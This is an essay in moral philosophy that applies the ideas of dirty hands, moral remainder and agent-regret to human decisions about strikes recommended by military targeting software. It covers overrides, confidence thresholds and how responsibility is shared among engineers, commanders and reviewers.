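In his 1965 essay *Ethical Consistency*, the philosopher Bernard Williams offered an explanation of how a wrong can remain after a correct decision. He compared moral conflicts with conflicts between desires. When two beliefs conflict and a person rejects one as false, nothing is left of it to regret, but a desire she sacrifices for a stronger one can persist. Williams thought that obligations are like desires in this respect, and philosophers call what persists the *moral remainder*. Fives (2024) objects that Williams still has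 to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that a better reason defeated.

The philosopher Michael Stocker distinguishes violations from mere harms. *50 Years of Dirty Hands*, an overview of the literature (Nick and de Wijze, 2023), reports considerable agreement with him that dirty hands involve betraying or violating people, principles or values. A dentist who hurts a consenting patient harms her without violating anything, so there is no moral remainder. Stocker also argues that a violation can count twice, once as a reason against the act while the person is deciding and again in judging the act afterward.

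In *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands* (2007), Kai Nielsen denies that any wrong remains when people take horrible measures to avoid worse evils. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that someone who faces two evils should choose the lesser one and does right by choosing it. She is not guilty, even if she feels guilty.

De Wijze (2022), in *Are 'Dirty Hands' Possible?*, and Eggert (2023), in *Dirty Hands Defended*, both defend the idea of dirty hands against the charge of incoherence. Eggert uses the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. If diverting the trolley is permissible, the justification is only that it saves five lives, since the one person has done nothing to lose the right not to be killed. Eggert concludes that this right is still intact, and that the bystander may owe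 an apology and some effort to repair the wrong.

Some philosophers avoid this conclusion by building the exception into the right, so that the person on the track never had a right against being killed to save five others. Eggert objects that rights would then be useless in deciding what to do, because nobody could tell what rights people had until they knew which acts were justified.

The duty to compensate does not by itself prove wrongdoing. In a well-known example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. She should pay for the furniture, but few people would call her guilty of anything. Nielsen could say the same about payments to a victim's family. His view has more trouble explaining the apology, since a person who has simply done right has nothing to apologize for, and a bereaved family could reasonably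 expect more than money. Eggert's account explains the apology better, without requiring Walzer's stronger claim that the person has committed a crime.

### Mistakes, bad luck and agent-regret

Unlike an officer who makes an honest mistake, Walzer's politician knows before he gives the order that he is about to wrong someone. Suppose an officer approves a strike on a man whom all the evidence identifies as a militant, and later learns that he was a shopkeeper. She knew that a mistake was possible, but she did not decide that the strike was worth killing a shopkeeper for.

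Suppose a second officer approved an equally good file on the same day, and that target really was a militant. Both officers took the same care and the same risk, yet many people would judge the first more harshly. Philosophers call this *moral luck*, meaning that how we judge a person depends partly on something outside that person's control.

Williams's best-known example is a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that a bystander does not, because he was the one who did it. Williams called this feeling *agent-regret*. It differs from remorse, which would imply that the driver was at fault. Agent-regret is also appropriate for the officer who killed the shopkeeper.

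De Wijze thinks agent-regret is too weak a response to dirty hands, because the politician has done more than cause a bad outcome. He proposes *tragic-remorse*, which combines remorse for a real violation with recognition of the circumstances that made it necessary. Nick and de Wijze write that people who feel it have an urge to justify themselves to those affected and to repair what harm they can. An officer can owe a family an honest explanation on either account, but only an officer with dirty hands has to explain why she knowingly wronged them.

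### Known wrongs and risked wrongs

Walzer's torture case also contains uncertainty, since the prisoner only "probably" knows where the bombs are. That doubt is about whether torturing him will save anyone, and the act is torture either way. In targeting, the doubt is often about whether the act wrongs anyone at all.

Suppose an officer strikes a man who has a 95 percent chance of being a fighter and would be alone when the missile hits. If the man is a fighter, his death may save lives, and on the usual view it does not wrong him. If he is a civilian, the strike wrongs him and saves nobody. Either way, the officer does not have dirty hands, because he does not achieve something good by wronging someone, as the politician does when he has the prisoner tortured. The officer acted wrongly if the risk was unreasonable, and made a tragic mistake if the risk was reasonable but the man was a civilian.

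Whether an override leaves the operator with dirty hands can depend on whether the operator knows that a civilian is near a real target, because the same explosion then does both the good and the wrong. It can also depend on whether someone is approving a policy that covers many strikes.

Walzer discusses the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's suggestion that an official can stop feeling guilty about a terrible act if it achieves its purpose. Walzer replies that "history has no powers of absolution." By the same reasoning, an early end to a war would not cancel the wrong an officer did by knowingly killing a civilian. But learning who a target was is different from waiting to see how events turn out, because the target was already a fighter or a civilian when the officer fired.

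### Four decisions

The table applies these distinctions to four decisions about a strike. Each verdict assumes that the operator chose reasonably on the evidence.

| Decision | Does the operator wrong anyone? | What the operator knows | Dirty hands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a strike on a real target, who later kills | Usually not, though people suffer harm | The target may be a fighter | Usually not |
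| Strikes despite a warning, to save others, and kills a civilian | Yes, on Eggert's account | A civilian will probably die | Yes |
| Accepts a well-supported recommendation that proves wrong | Yes, judged by the facts | Some risk of error remains | No |
| Breaks a required procedure to prevent a greater harm | Only if the breach violates someone's claim | She is breaking the procedure | Sometimes |

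**Refusing a strike.** A reviewer rejects a recommended target because the evidence gives only an 85 percent chance that the man is a militant, and her force requires 90 percent for planned strikes. A month later, he kills six people in a market. The army owed those people protection, but they could not demand a killing that the evidence did not justify. The militant wronged them. The reviewer failed to prevent their deaths, which most people regard as less serious than killing, and she had good reason to refuse the strike. She may feel something like agent-regret, but she does not have dirty hands.

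The answer is less clear if the reviewer was certain about the target. Suppose a rocket crew is about to fire on a town, and the only way to stop it is to bomb the house where it has parked, next to a crowded shelter. The reviewer refuses because the strike would kill far more people than the rockets probably will. That is the right decision, but she knows that some residents may die because of it. Walzer thinks a politician who refuses to torture fails the citizens he should protect but keeps his hands clean. Christina Nick disagrees, arguing that once someone faces such a conflict, every choice violates something. On Nick's view, the reviewer still owes the residents something.

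**Striking despite a warning.** An officer has four minutes before a missile launcher fires on a town. The software warns that a man standing beside the launcher is probably a civilian, and earlier video shows him arriving with a fruit cart. She believes the warning. She also has good reason to think that the missile will kill about 20 residents and that only a strike on the launcher can stop it in time. She strikes, saving the town and killing the fruit seller.

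This case is the closest of the four to Walzer's example. The fruit seller did nothing to lose his right to live, and the officer's justification concerns the residents, not him. She knew he would probably die but still judged the strike right. If Eggert is correct about the trolley, the officer has wronged the fruit seller.

Many writers on just war would disagree. According to Nick and de Wijze, the standard view is that soldiers who follow the principles of just war do nothing morally wrong, so they cannot have dirty hands. Michael Neu replies that even a justified war leaves a moral remainder, a position Walzer has rejected. The standard view is right that the officer is not a murderer. But it is not much of an answer to the family of the fruit seller, who can accept that the strike was proportionate and still ask why the fruit seller had to die for strangers.

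The case is different when the target himself is the person the software identifies as a probable civilian. An officer who shoots him on a hunch that he is carrying a bomb may sincerely want to save others, but the evidence does not justify killing him. The killing is therefore not right on balance, and calling it a case of dirty hands would make the officer look better than he deserves. If the officer instead had strong independent evidence that the software was wrong, but the man turned out to be a civilian, the killing was an honest mistake.

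A similar dispute concerns strikes that kill the intended person. De Wijze has argued that even justified targeted killings leave a moral remainder. Tamar Meisels denies this for killings that comply with the principles of just war. The dispute applies to approvals as much as to overrides, since on de Wijze's view an operator who follows a correct recommendation to kill a particular militant may also have dirty hands.

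Suppose an officer accepts well-supported advice that proves wrong. Recent images and an independent informant both support the software's identification, and she has no feasible way to check further. She approves the strike, and it kills the wrong man. If liability depends on the facts, as McMahan argues, the strike wronged him. But the officer did not know this, and his death did not save anyone. She made an honest mistake, though the force still owes his family an explanation and compensation. A reviewer who approved the same name after 20 seconds cannot claim the same innocence, because he had not read the file containing the supporting evidence.

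**Breaking a procedure.** Suppose a force requires a second officer to confirm every strike, which takes ten minutes. An officer watching live video sees a launcher that will be ready to fire in five minutes. She strikes without waiting for confirmation and kills only the crew. She has knowingly broken a rule, but nobody seems to have a complaint against her. Walzer compares dirty hands to civil disobedience, in which people break a law for moral reasons and accept the punishment. The officer is closer to the civil disobedient than to the politician with dirty hands. She should report what she did and let the force decide whether to discipline her.

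Some procedures, however, protect particular people. If the officer skips a check for civilians in the house next door even though she has time for it, the residents have a complaint even if the missile misses them. Police ethics has a related problem, named after the film *Dirty Harry*, in which an officer violates a suspect's rights to find a hostage. The suspect can say that the officer wronged him, even if the hostage benefited.

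Overriding a recommendation to strike can also involve doing something the operator knows is wrong. Suppose an analyst is convinced that a target is a school, but her commander will not listen. She falsely reports that the drone has lost its video link, which delays the strike until morning, when a new photograph shows that the target is a school. Her lie saved the children, but it also deceived a commander who was entitled to the truth from her. If she had no honest way to stop the strike, her hands are slightly dirty, but few people would want her to have acted differently.

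### Whether restraint is also dirty

Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter published by the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, a US Defense Department institute, argues that holding back can itself do moral harm. It gives the example of a commander who chooses a familiar but slower or less discriminating human process over a more precise but less proven AI system. If the AI system could reasonably have reduced civilian harm, the commander has accepted avoidable deaths to feel morally safe. Filler concludes that commanders never have a clean option, because every option causes harm that leaves a moral residue.

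The argument is right that doing nothing is not automatically innocent. *Seductions of Power* reports that many prominent writers on political ethics regard a refusal to use necessary force as irresponsible. A reviewer who rejected every name to protect her conscience would neglect the people her army should defend. Filler accepts, however, that a simpler, more predictable system may be ethically preferable to the most advanced one.

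But the view that no option is clean depends on equating harm with wrong. The people the militant killed in the market suffered a terrible harm after the reviewer's decision, but she did not violate any claim they had on her. If harm alone were enough for dirty hands, a surgeon who correctly refused to perform a hopeless operation would have them too.

The claim that every choice is dirty can also excuse bad targeting, because a commander who attacks from an unchecked list can describe the result as part of the tragedy of command. Nick and de Wijze report a common worry that the idea of dirty hands gives people a convenient excuse for terrible acts. Filler does not intend this, and calls trusting an algorithm without questioning it a failure of command, but a commander could still quote the chapter selectively to excuse an attack.

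An act is a case of dirty hands only if it was right on balance, so the concept offers little excuse for a wrongful override. If the reports about Minab are accurate, the commanders who bypassed the warnings could have postponed strikes on fixed sites. Their decision would then be a wrong that could not be justified as the lesser of two evils, and so not a case of dirty hands.

Someone who pleads necessity also has to explain why the same necessity keeps recurring. The Stanford entry argues that people whose circumstances force them to do wrong should try to change those circumstances. A force may have to rush one decision when a launcher appears without warning. If it rushes hundreds every day because its list is too long for its staff, it should shorten the list or train more reviewers, and its appeal to necessity weakens each day it does neither.

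### The operator, the threshold and many hands

A commander who authorizes a thousand strikes at 95 percent certainty can expect about 50 mistaken killings. Unlike a single strike on one man, the program does both the good and the wrong, as the politician's order does. So if anyone in the chain has dirty hands because of misidentified targets, it is more likely the commander who approved the threshold than the reviewer who approved one name.

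Drivers benefit from a highway and choose to use it, while the civilians whom the software mistakes for militants usually gain nothing from the program and cannot opt out of it. This difference answers the objection that every large public project leads to deaths, and that nobody says highway engineers have dirty hands even though they can predict that people will die on the road. The highway comparison also fails if the force could easily have added a check that would have spared most of the 50, because the commander then cannot claim that doing right required those deaths.

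The reviewer's hands are not entirely clean either. Someone who has approved 200 strikes at 95 percent certainty can expect that about ten of them killed the wrong person, and so knows roughly what the program does, even without knowing which files were wrong. The reviewer differs from the commander mainly in having less power, since the reviewer can object or ask for a transfer but cannot change the threshold. Walzer thinks that ordinary people probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things, and that politicians give up this right when they seek office. A general who sought command is more like the politician than a junior analyst who was posted to the job is.

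In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. He preferred to ask what each official did, knew and could have prevented, and rejected blaming whoever is at the top or the organization as a whole. For a strike, that means looking separately at an engineer who knew that the test data came from a different region, a commander who accepted the threshold anyway, and a reviewer who knew about neither the data nor the threshold.

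Filler similarly holds developers responsible for foreseeable design faults, operators for their judgments about the particular situation, and commanders for the decision to use the system. One person's guilt does not reduce another's. If the commander and the engineer both knew that the software was unreliable, each is fully answerable for what he or she knew.

The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein uses the term "spattered hands" for aid agencies that are implicated in harm mainly through what others do, as when armed groups exploit their food and medicine and the aid prolongs a war. A reviewer who approves a strike based on a record someone else falsified is in a partly similar position, although the reviewer means to kill the target and aid workers do not mean to harm anyone. "Spattered hands" still describes this reviewer better than "dirty hands" does, and it avoids making the reviewer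 a moral crumple zone who absorbs the blame for the people who falsified the record.

Thompson also argued that democratic leaders who dirty their hands do so with the citizens' consent. The Stanford entry counters that citizens who opposed the act do not have dirty hands. Consent is even harder to establish in targeting, because voters rarely learn what threshold their armed forces use. A citizen who supports a war may share some responsibility for deaths that any war would cause, but has not agreed to an error rate that the government keeps secret.

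### Feeling clean

Software cannot take over any of this guilt. *AI and the future of IR*, an article on moral agency in international relations, argues that machines currently lack the "reflexive autonomy" such agency requires. But software can still make people feel less guilty. Filler calls military AI a possible "moral car wash" because layers of calculation and confidence scores can let leaders see a killing as authorized by the system rather than as their own choice.

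In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, Schwarz recalls that as early as 1956 the philosopher Günther Anders described computers as "electronic conscience automatons" that take over responsibility while the human stands aside, washing his hands. Schwarz adds that people who rely on such systems may gradually lose their skill at making moral decisions. If so, an operator could feel no guilt because she no longer notices the reasons for it.

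These arguments are mainly philosophical and do not measure how much guilt software removes. Other cases suggest that people who are distant from a killing can still suffer over it. Filler notes that drone crews who watch people for long periods often suffer psychologically instead of becoming detached. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, describe the US pilot Claude Eatherly, who felt immense guilt over his relatively minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima. A reviewer who sees only names and scores, however, may feel nothing after approving a strike that a drone crew would remember for years. How guilty someone feels is therefore not a reliable sign of what they have done.

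Walzer's example of a firing squad helps separate harmless comfort from self-deception. Some squads give a few members rifles loaded with blanks, so nobody knows who fired a fatal shot. If the execution is justified, Walzer sees nothing wrong with this trick, because it spares innocent people a painful feeling. But if a member believes the prisoner is innocent and still takes comfort in the blanks, he cannot take that belief very seriously.

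The officer who accepted good advice and killed the wrong man may reasonably take some comfort from having relied on a careful system and an independent source, but the officer who knew about the fruit seller may not, because a high score for the launcher does not justify disregarding his claim. Responsibility is also harder to escape in a targeting chain than in a firing squad, where some of the rifles are loaded with blanks. The engineer, the commander and the reviewer may each think that someone else made the real decision, but if the strike needed all of their contributions, each of them shares responsibility for it.
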